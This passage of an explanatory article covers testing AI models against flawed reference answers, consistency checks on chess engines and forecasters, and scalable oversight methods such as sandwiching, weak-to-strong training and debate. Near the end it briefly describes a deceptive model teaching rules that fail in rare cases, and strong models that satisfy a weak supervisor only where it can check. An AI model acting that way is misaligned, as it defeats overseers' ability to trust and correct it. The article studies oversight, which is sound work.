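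agreement = mr + (1 − m)(1 − r)

For a perfect model, m is 1 and the formula gives r. If the reference is right 90% of the time, a perfect model therefore scores 90%. A copy of the reference scores 100%, although it gets a tenth of the questions wrong. (The formula does not cover the copy, because its errors are not independent.)

With m = 0.95 and r = 0.90, we would expect these results on 1,000 questions:

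| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 | 95 |
| Model wrong | 45 | 5 |

The model and the reference agree on 860 questions, or 86%. The reference is wrong in 95 of the 140 disagreements, or about 68%. Someone who trusted the reference would conclude that the model is wrong 14% of the time, nearly three times the true rate.

As long as errors are independent and r is above one half, a better model still has a higher expected score. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 2r − 1 points of expected agreement, or 0.8 in this example. But the expected score of a model with independent errors is never above r, so a score well above r is a sign that the model shares the reference's mistakes.

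### Shared errors

Models and references often do share mistakes. Some questions are hard for both, and the model may have learned from the reference's answers. Let s be the share of questions that both get wrong. The reference is wrong on 1 − r of the questions, and the model is right on 1 − r − s. Both are therefore right on m − (1 − r − s), and adding the questions that both get wrong gives:

agreement = m + r − 1 + 2s

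In the table below, m is still 0.95 and r is still 0.90. The last column assumes that someone reviews every disagreement without error and corrects the model's score.

| Both wrong | Agreement | Disagreements that are the reference's errors | Model's score after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent errors) | 86% | 68% | 95.5% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 75% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The model's true accuracy is 95% in every row. Reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal shared errors, so in the last row the model looks perfect. Checking a random sample of the agreements would help, since about one in 19 of them is wrong.

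Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. A weaker model that is right on only 90% of the questions but shares half of its errors with the reference agrees with the reference on 90% of them, while the better model with independent errors agrees on only 86%.

### Physics answers that experts first marked wrong

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was right. Its final score with web search was 49 out of 50.

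This is good evidence against the original answers, because the reviewers found errors in the solutions rather than deferring to the model. The answers are also numbers that are hard to guess, so two separate calculations are unlikely to reach the same wrong one by chance. However, some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. If a tool introduced a mistake that Astra also made, the test would count Astra's answer as correct.

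*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review. GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, answered four sets of physics questions, and physicists examined all 250 questions on which the original graders had rejected its answers. In 143 cases the question or the reference answer was defective, in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the other 12 the model was wrong.

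One relativity question had a reference answer of −√2, although the reference solution's algebra gives 2 − √2. The question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither can be negative, so a reader can rule out −√2 without solving the problem. In another case, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

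The reviewers could see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them. Two people reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer then settled. But in 34 of those 56, the first two disagreed only about whether to blame the question or the grader. The main conclusion, that few of the failures were the model's fault, is therefore more secure than the exact breakdown of causes.

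This review covered only rejected answers. Physicists checked every question in a separate set of 50 on condensed matter theory and found defects in 30. In four attempts at each question, GPT-5.6-Sol had given at least one accepted answer to 36 of the 50, so at least 16 of the defective questions were among those 36. Some of its answers to them may still have been reasonable, since many of the defects were missing assumptions.

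Question writers can introduce a similar bias before a test is finished. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies. All the questions went through some review, but the writers gave an extra check to those that no model had solved. A writer's wrong answer was therefore less likely to get that check if a model had given the same answer.

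### Knee X-rays with two sets of labels

Sometimes nobody can establish which reference is right. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, with and without advice from an AI classifier. The classifier had learned from labels in the same public repository as the X-rays. The researchers chose the images so that it matched the repository's labels on 70% of them.

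They scored the students against the repository's labels and against those of a new panel of one radiologist and two trainees. The panel graded the images separately, without seeing the repository's labels, and then discussed their disagreements.

| Reference | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Independent panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

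The second row leaves out 23 images that the panel considered indeterminate, which accounts for much of the change. On the remaining 27 images, the repository's labels show no significant benefit either (p = 0.087). The labels also matter, because the benefit was still not significant when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones as either all healthy or all diseased.

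Most of the apparent benefit came from the indeterminate images. For these, seeing the classifier's advice moved 116 decisions towards the repository's label and 26 away from it. The classifier had learned the repository's way of labelling, so students who followed its advice tended to agree with the repository, whether or not the repository's labels were medically correct.

Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the measured benefit depended on which experts supplied the reference. The study did not show that the repository's labels were wrong. The panel members' initial grades agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), and the panel members tended to grade more severely than the repository.

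### Speech recognisers that copy mistakes

Speech recognition offers clearer evidence, because people can check the transcript against the recording. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) studied VoxPopuli, a standard test made from European Parliament speeches. Its reference transcripts often leave out an audible "Thank you, Mr President" at the start of a speech.

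To find such errors, the researchers had four speech recognisers transcribe each clip. They flagged an error wherever all four made the same correction to the reference, for a total of 1,113. Four models could share a mistake, so the researchers compared the results with corrections that people had made to some of the clips. People had also made 93% of the corrections that the models agreed on in those clips.

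The six models with the best scores on VoxPopuli reproduced 18% to 30% of the flagged errors, while models with clearly worse scores reproduced at most 10%. About 3% of the words in the reference transcripts contain a flagged error, so a model can't get its error rate below 3%, the equivalent of scoring above r, without copying some of them.

When the researchers cut a clip down to a short stretch around the error, several of the models usually wrote what the speaker had said, so these models had not simply misheard the words. Adding unrelated conversation to the end of a full clip had a similar effect on five of them. The models seem to recognise the sound of the test recordings and then follow the patterns in the test's transcripts. Lebryk and colleagues do not know how training produced this behaviour.

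### What this means for interpretability

A probe's error is the difference between its prediction and the label, so it includes any error in the label. If the two kinds of error are independent and average zero, their squares add:

measured error² = probe error² + label error²

Suppose a probe's typical error against an engine's scores is 50 centipawns, and the scores are typically off by 30. The probe's typical error against the true value is then √(50² − 30²) = 40 centipawns. Rerunning the engine can show how much its scores vary, but not the mistakes it makes every time.

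*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict how much a piece contributes to a chess position. Each label is the difference between two Stockfish scores, one with the piece on the board and one without it, so an error in either score affects the label. The network's predictions differ from these labels, computed with Stockfish 17 at depth 20, by about 65 centipawns on average. Their distance from the piece's true value could be smaller or larger.

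Label errors matter only if the claim is about the true value. They don't affect claims about Stockfish 8's concept scores, because those claims are about what a formula computes.

A reference can also mark a correct step as invalid. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a set of tax problems whose instructions set a minimum of zero for one line. The program that calculated the reference answers left out this rule, and restoring it changed 27 of 300 answers. A model that followed the instructions could therefore lose marks for a correct step. In a set of bankruptcy problems, an intermediate answer gave $4,450 as the most property a debtor could protect, but the final answer protected $8,200. At least one of these answers must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which.

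The same caution applies when a network seems to find the best move in a middle layer and then drop it. If the engine has found a forced checkmate, the network has clearly lost a winning move. But if the engine rates its move only 20 centipawns higher, the engine may be wrong, and the last layer may have corrected the same mistake in the middle layer.

### Settling a disagreement

In games, the least demanding option is a deeper search. Researchers should make the engine give its own move and the model's the same amount of search, because the engine may have rejected the model's move after barely examining it. If possible, they should repeat the test with a different engine. More search usually improves an engine's answers, but KataGo's results on Go endgames showed that it can also make them worse.

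An exact reference can sometimes settle part of the problem. For example, if both lines of play reach positions with seven pieces or fewer, a tablebase can give the result of each position. The remaining step is to check whether either player could have done better earlier.

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a student contest problem in which a simple calculation exposed an error in the reference answer. A dragon made of linked benches moves along a curved path, and the task is to find the highest head speed at which no handle exceeds 2 metres per second. The reference, a prize-winning paper, gave 1.406 metres per second. But at one point a handle moves 1.6048 times as fast as the head, so at that head speed it would reach 1.406 × 1.6048 = 2.26 metres per second. The correct answer is 2 / 1.6048 = 1.246 metres per second.

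Twelve models found the correct answer but lost marks because it differed from the paper's. The paper calculated speeds only at whole seconds and missed the peak, so its highest ratio was 1.4222. Multiplying its two figures gives exactly 2, so checking those figures alone would have found nothing wrong. The error became visible only when someone calculated what happened between whole seconds.

Where no exact check exists, researchers can ask more experts. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. On difficult questions where each is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. Researchers most need a vote on disputed cases, but these are often difficult, so voting may help less there.

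Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, found this pattern in chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists. Three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but only about 63% of the time when the five had split three to two. Radiologists were clearly better than AI models at finding medical devices such as tubes in the unanimous cases, but slightly worse in the split ones. Averaging over all the cases would hide much of this difference between radiologists and models. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, and they treat a tie-breaker's decision as one more opinion, not as the truth.

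Experts are more useful when they solve a problem before reading the model's solution, because a persuasive but wrong solution may lead them to repeat its mistake. For one of their physics tests, Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers, so each reviewer solved the problems before judging the model's replies.

Some disagreements will remain unsettled, and researchers can then report a range for the model's score. Suppose reviewers settle 100 of the 140 disagreements in the earlier example and find the model right in 68. Its score is then between 92.8% and 96.8%, depending on how many of the other 40 it got right. This range still assumes that the model was right wherever it agreed with the reference.

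### When checking is easier than finding

A model can also settle a disagreement by supplying a proof that others can check, even if nobody else could have found the answer. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes many divisions, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

Chess has a similar difference. Suppose each side always has 30 legal moves and White claims to have a forced checkmate in three moves. White moves three times and Black twice, so a program that tried everything would have to examine 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines. To check White's claim, it only has to examine one move for White at each turn and every possible reply by Black, which is 30² = 900 lines.

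The only problem in *TheoPhysEval* that Astra failed when it had web search also seems easier to check than to solve. It asks for a simple differential equation that produces a given curve. No model found one, but anyone could test a proposed equation by solving it on a computer and comparing the curves. Someone writing such a problem can start from the equation.

Checking can still take too much computation. If Black has 30 replies at every turn, verifying a checkmate in 15 moves would require checking 30¹⁴ lines, far too many for any computer. If White's moves leave Black only two replies each time, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 lines. Whether anyone can check the claim therefore depends on the position as well as the length of the win.

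Claims that something doesn't exist are often harder to check. To prove that White has no forced checkmate, someone has to find an answer to every attack White could try.

Other claims depend on facts outside the argument. Wu and colleagues used Lean to check units, ranges and consistency in the models' answers. In a problem about designing a solar power plant, these checks could confirm that the plant output stated in a model's answer met the required 60 megawatts, but not that the mirrors would produce it. A proof also can't establish whether a blurred X-ray shows early osteoarthritis.

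In a chess position with most of the pieces still on the board, a model may prefer a quiet move that the engine scores slightly lower. Usually neither can supply a proof short enough to check. Researchers then have to leave the disagreement open or test whether the model's judgements are at least consistent with one another.

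## Testing a model without a stronger reference

A model's answers can contradict each other even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Argentina can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong, whatever happens later.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general test on this idea:

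if P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

The x's are inputs and f(x) is the model's answer. P is a relation between the inputs that a person can check, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must then satisfy. A violation proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but usually doesn't show which.

### Contradictions in chess engines

In chess, let v(x) be the engine's estimate of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Fluri and colleagues used four rules:

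- **Mirrored position:** v(x) = v(x′), where x′ gives White's position to Black and Black's to White, and changes whose turn it is.
- **Rotated or reflected board:** v(x) = v(Tx), where T turns or flips the board. This applies only without pawns or castling, because pawns move in one direction.
- **Forced move:** v(x) = −v(y), where y is the position after the only legal move.
- **Recommended move:** v(x) = −v(y), where y is the position after the engine's preferred move.

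The last two rules have a minus sign because the second estimate is for the opponent.

The researchers ran Leela with 400 nodes per position on 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. For the rotation rule, they used 200,000 random positions with eight pieces. They also tested Stockfish 15.1 on the same positions, with enough search to match Leela's strength. The table gives the share of positions where the two estimates differed by more than a given amount.

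| Check | Leela, over 0.25 | Leela, over 0.5 | Stockfish, over 0.25 | Stockfish, over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 0.6% | 0.09% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Recommended move | 0.2% | 0.03% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Forced move | 0.05% | 0.01% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Mirrored position | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Leela's evaluations were badly inconsistent in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

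Leela's excellent result on mirrored positions is probably due to its design. Networks like AlphaZero's receive the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a position and its mirrored version are almost the same input. If the design guarantees the result, it is little evidence that Leela has good judgement.

Stockfish's figures aren't directly comparable with Leela's, because its scoring exaggerates the differences. It gives a score of 1 or −1 to any position it evaluates as almost certainly won or lost, while Leela does so only when it finds a forced checkmate. A fairer comparison is between two versions of Stockfish that the researchers matched for strength, one with a neural network and one with the older hand-written evaluation. The hand-written version had differences above 0.5 in 0.2–0.4% of positions, depending on the check, compared with 0.8–1.8% for the neural network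 version. It needed about 50 times as many nodes to play as well, and the extra search may explain its better consistency. Equally strong engines can still differ a lot in how often their evaluations are inconsistent.

A deliberate search also finds contradictions more often than random sampling does. The researchers used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined the positions where Leela's evaluations were most inconsistent. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.2–0.5% of the positions the algorithm tried, compared with 0.05% of random ones.

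One critic objected that Leela might not be superhuman when searching only a few hundred nodes. The researchers replied that a 2021 version had an estimated rating of about 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000, both above any human player's. The critic largely accepted this, but had also found that in one published example, a similar version of Leela found the winning move in both forms of the position after about 12,000 nodes, or a few seconds of search. So these are mistakes by a superhuman player, but some of them disappear with more search.

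### Contradictions in forecasts

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which were current at the time, on 380 forecasting questions. The researchers scored violations from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the probability unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
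| Forecasts move in the only possible direction over time, as with sporting records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations of the rewording rule. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording and conditional-probability rules did not fall.

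The method also works for decisions with no agreed right answer. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

Do contradictions predict inaccurate forecasts? Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten rules. They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, this profit is

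−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The result is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.06 for 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss the correct total by 0.1, but the second result is larger because the measure penalises mistakes more heavily when a forecast is close to certainty.

The researchers then compared these violations with forecasting error on questions whose outcomes were known. Violations of the rule Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) correlated most strongly with error. Across forecasters, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The correlation partly reflects that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

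A forecaster can satisfy the simpler rules without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks, though it would fail the best one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to fit one rule, neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other rules reliably improved.

### Consistent but wrong

Newer models often make the same mistake however someone asks the question. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions and variations of them, such as reordered options, paraphrases and translations. They scored the consistency of each set of answers from 0 to 1. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of these, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variation.

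Consistency still helped predict whether an answer was correct. The paper's counts imply that 5.8% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 33.7% of the others. Most wrong answers were highly consistent, mainly because about 90% of all answers were. Keeping only the highly consistent answers would reduce the error rate by a third, but the remaining errors would be the hardest to detect.

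Asking a second model is a limited check because both models can get the same items wrong. In one study, two models were both wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they shared, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some of the 282 could be mistakes in the answer key, which the researchers assumed was correct.

More self-consistent models can even make more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write something to a specification and then judge whether it met that specification. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that the answer became "none of the above", then answer it. The more self-consistent models reproduced more mistakes from a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. This is only a correlation,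 but a plausible reason is that a model will approve its own error if it applies the same wrong idea when it writes and when it checks.

### Using a longer search as the reference

A model with more time can sometimes act as a reference for the same model with less. For Leela, researchers can treat the move it chooses after a long search as the answer key for its quick choice. Fluri and colleagues' results for the recommended-move rule show how much search helps:

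| Nodes per position | 1 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference over 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Difference over 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

Search also corrected nearly all of the forgotten puzzles, where Leela's value estimates usually contradicted its choice of move.

But the long search relies on the same networks as the quick answer, so it may be slow to try a move the policy network underrates. In Leela's formula, an untried move gets an exploration bonus of C × P × √N, where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of tries so far. Suppose C is 2 and the move starts 0.2 behind the current favourite. Ignoring the favourite's own small bonus, the search first tries the move when 2 × P × √N exceeds 0.2. The number of tries needed rises a hundredfold for each tenfold drop in P, from about 100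 when P is 1% to about 10,000 when P is 0.1%.

Trying the right move may not be enough to solve a position. In Plaskett's puzzle, Leela gave the winning first move a high enough probability to try it early but still missed the mate, presumably because its value network misevaluated the positions that followed.

Search can avoid the network's errors when it reaches the end of a game, because the rules then determine the result. If a long search overturns the quick answer by finding a forced checkmate, the quick answer was almost certainly wrong. When the quick answer and the long search agree on a quiet position, they may share a mistake.

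Asking a language model to try again has a similar weakness. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a question with different reasoning prompts, about 70% of the highly consistent wrong answers were identical every time.

### Testing methods on networks with known contents

Contradictions and longer searches can expose wrong answers, but they don't test an explanation of how a model reaches its answers. To test an explanation, researchers can first try their interpretation method on a network they already understand. One way to make such a network is to translate a program directly into weights, as the compiler Tracr does for transformers. Because the weights aren't learned through training, researchers know what each part of the network computes.

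In Nim, for example, a researcher could compile one network that calculates the XOR of all the piles and another that uses Riis's shortcut of comparing the current board with the previous one. Both would make the right reply whenever the previous board had an XOR of zero, so their moves would not distinguish them. A second researcher, who doesn't know which network is which, would then have to identify the method each one uses. Relying only on a probe might well fail, because the probe could find the same XOR in both networks.

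Researchers make a large assumption when they expect a method that works on a compiled network to work on a trained one too. A compiled network can keep each variable in its own activations, while training may spread a variable across many activations and store several variables in the same ones. A trained network may also combine several algorithms, or use one that nobody would think to write as a program. Because compiled networks are easier cases, a method that fails on one is unlikely to be reliable on a trained network. Researchers could make the test more realistic by mixing the variables in a compiled network's activations without changing its output.

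Even a fully known model doesn't always provide a good answer key for explanations. In a model that calculates y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, researchers often treat the coefficients β₁ and β₂ as the correct importance of the two inputs. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that these coefficients are the same for every case, although a good explanation of one prediction may not suit another. Several standard measures also compare only the order or sign of the importances, so they would give an explanation the same score whether the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

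Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE, which needs no answer key. It measures how well the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important predict the model's output on their own, using other cases in the dataset. This can expose an explanation that hides a model's reliance on a protected characteristic such as race. But an input can predict the output without causing it, so if two inputs nearly always change together, an explanation could score well by naming one when the model uses only the other. AXE also applies only to explanations that rank inputs, in models that work with tables of data.

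### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can take a similar test. If an interpretation captures something real about a model, learning it should help a person predict what the model does in new cases. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero and four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700.

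They began with AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. They looked for a list of numbers v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations t moves into the preferred line and a rejected line. (A v consisting only of zeros would also satisfy this, so the fit has to exclude it.) If v represents a concept, the concept is at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the rejected ones.

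To check their technique, the researchers applied a similar one to strategic themes that people had already labelled. Pushing AlphaZero's activations towards the vector v for a theme could help its network solve puzzles on that theme. This supports the technique for known concepts, though not necessarily for new ones.

Two filters removed most of the candidates:

1. **Teachability.** The researchers collected positions that illustrated a concept and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, with training on random positions as a comparison. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
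2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild v from patterns of activations in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both filters. A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, but some people may already know it.

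One concept involved provoking a weakness. In an opening position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which encouraged Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if Black had not moved the pawn.

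Each grandmaster tried puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles and then tried new ones. The researchers never named or described the concepts. The later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
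| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because the usual calculation gives at least 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses. The gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error instead of seven times, which is much weaker evidence of an improvement.

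The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The AI students were compared using random positions, but no grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero lines for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the lessons may only have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Been Kim, one of the researchers, says in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching such players one new thing. If so, it would be remarkable for them to learn a new concept from four examples, so the simpler explanation is more plausible.

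A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable test of whether someone has learned to predict AlphaZero, but it doesn't show that they now play better chess, which an independent engine could help measure. The study also doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose its moves, because the grandmasters learned from its lines of play, not its activations. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept, and its results don't support much more than that.

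### Learning from a model in conversation

The grandmasters had to work out each concept from examples. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models teach their concepts in dialogue instead. The model would track what the person understands, answer questions and set suitable exercises. A chess model, for instance, could give examples of an unfamiliar concept and then quiz the player to find gaps in their understanding.

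To measure how well the teaching worked, researchers would show the person new cases and ask what the model would do. For example, someone who has learned how a model rates responses should be able to predict which new ones it will rate highly. If researchers can't get the model's own judgement, they would have to measure something less direct, such as whether a chess player's rating improves. The paper proposes this approach but doesn't test it.

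If a person succeeded, that would show that the lesson predicts the model's behaviour, but not that it describes the cause. Models often can't accurately explain why they behave as they do. A deceptive model could also teach a rule that works in ordinary cases and fails in rare, important ones, so someone other than the model should choose the test cases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's cooperation, unlike debate, where a second model has an incentive to expose the first one's errors. For models that might be deceptive, they suggest changing the model's activations during the conversation and asking it to explain the effects. Researchers could then check at least part of the explanation against the changes they made.

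## Oversight experiments that hide the reference from the overseer

Researchers can use a reference system to test an overseer as well as a model. They ask a weak overseer to judge a stronger system's answers without seeing the answer key, then count how often the overseer was right. The overseer, either a person or a smaller model, stands in for people who will have to supervise systems that no reference can check.

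The overseer's accuracy needs a baseline. If a model is right 75% of the time, an overseer who accepts every answer without checking also scores 75%.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed an early version of this design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it in 2022 under the name sandwiching. The model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to match the experts with the model's help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used a simpler version in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), replacing the experts with a fixed answer key.

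In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*, they found that participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

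Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55%. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person accepts the model's answer to every unfamiliar question, the pair scores 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%, even though nobody has judged an argument or caught a mistake. This advantage disappears as models learn more. If the model already knows everything the person knows and still scores 70% overall, the pair also scores 70%.

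### Weak-to-strong generalisation

An overseer can also supply the labels for training a stronger model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

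PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, "supervisor" is the small model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 40% and 80%, the PGR is (60 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 50%. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

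The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

In the chess task, the models had to name the first move of Lichess puzzles. The performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping, in which each model labels examples for a slightly larger one. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language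 tasks and not at all on the preference task.

The students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, a sign that the students had copied some mistakes. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

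Burns and colleagues give two reasons why real oversight may be harder than in their experiments. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than the student models copied a small model's mistakes. The students' original training data also included human-level answers to similar questions, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge may not appear in any text.

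*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work that followed. Some researchers improved the weak labels in repeated rounds or kept only answers that were consistent with one another. Others related the student's possible gain mathematically to how far it departs from the weak labels. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that strong models satisfied a weak supervisor on prompts it understood but remained misaligned on prompts it did not. This is worrying because the supervisor could not discover the failure by checking the cases it understands.

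### Consultancy and debate

Other methods give the overseer arguments to judge. In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer and a weaker judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this resembles ordinary use, where a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers, in the hope that the truthful side can persuade the judge more easily.

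Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the consultant and as both debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But the researchers had made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score only 50%.

Debate had mixed results compared with having the judge answer the question alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article helped more than debate did. On text questions where everyone had the same information, debate improved the accuracy of GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

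Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When the model argued without an opponent, it was about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent led judges to reject many more of the wrong answers, though they also rejected some right ones. This is the study's best argument for debate, because a training method that rewards convincing mistakes would reinforce them.

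### When people expect the model to be right

Recchia and colleagues tested human overseers who knew the model was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered once alone and once after talking to GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers.

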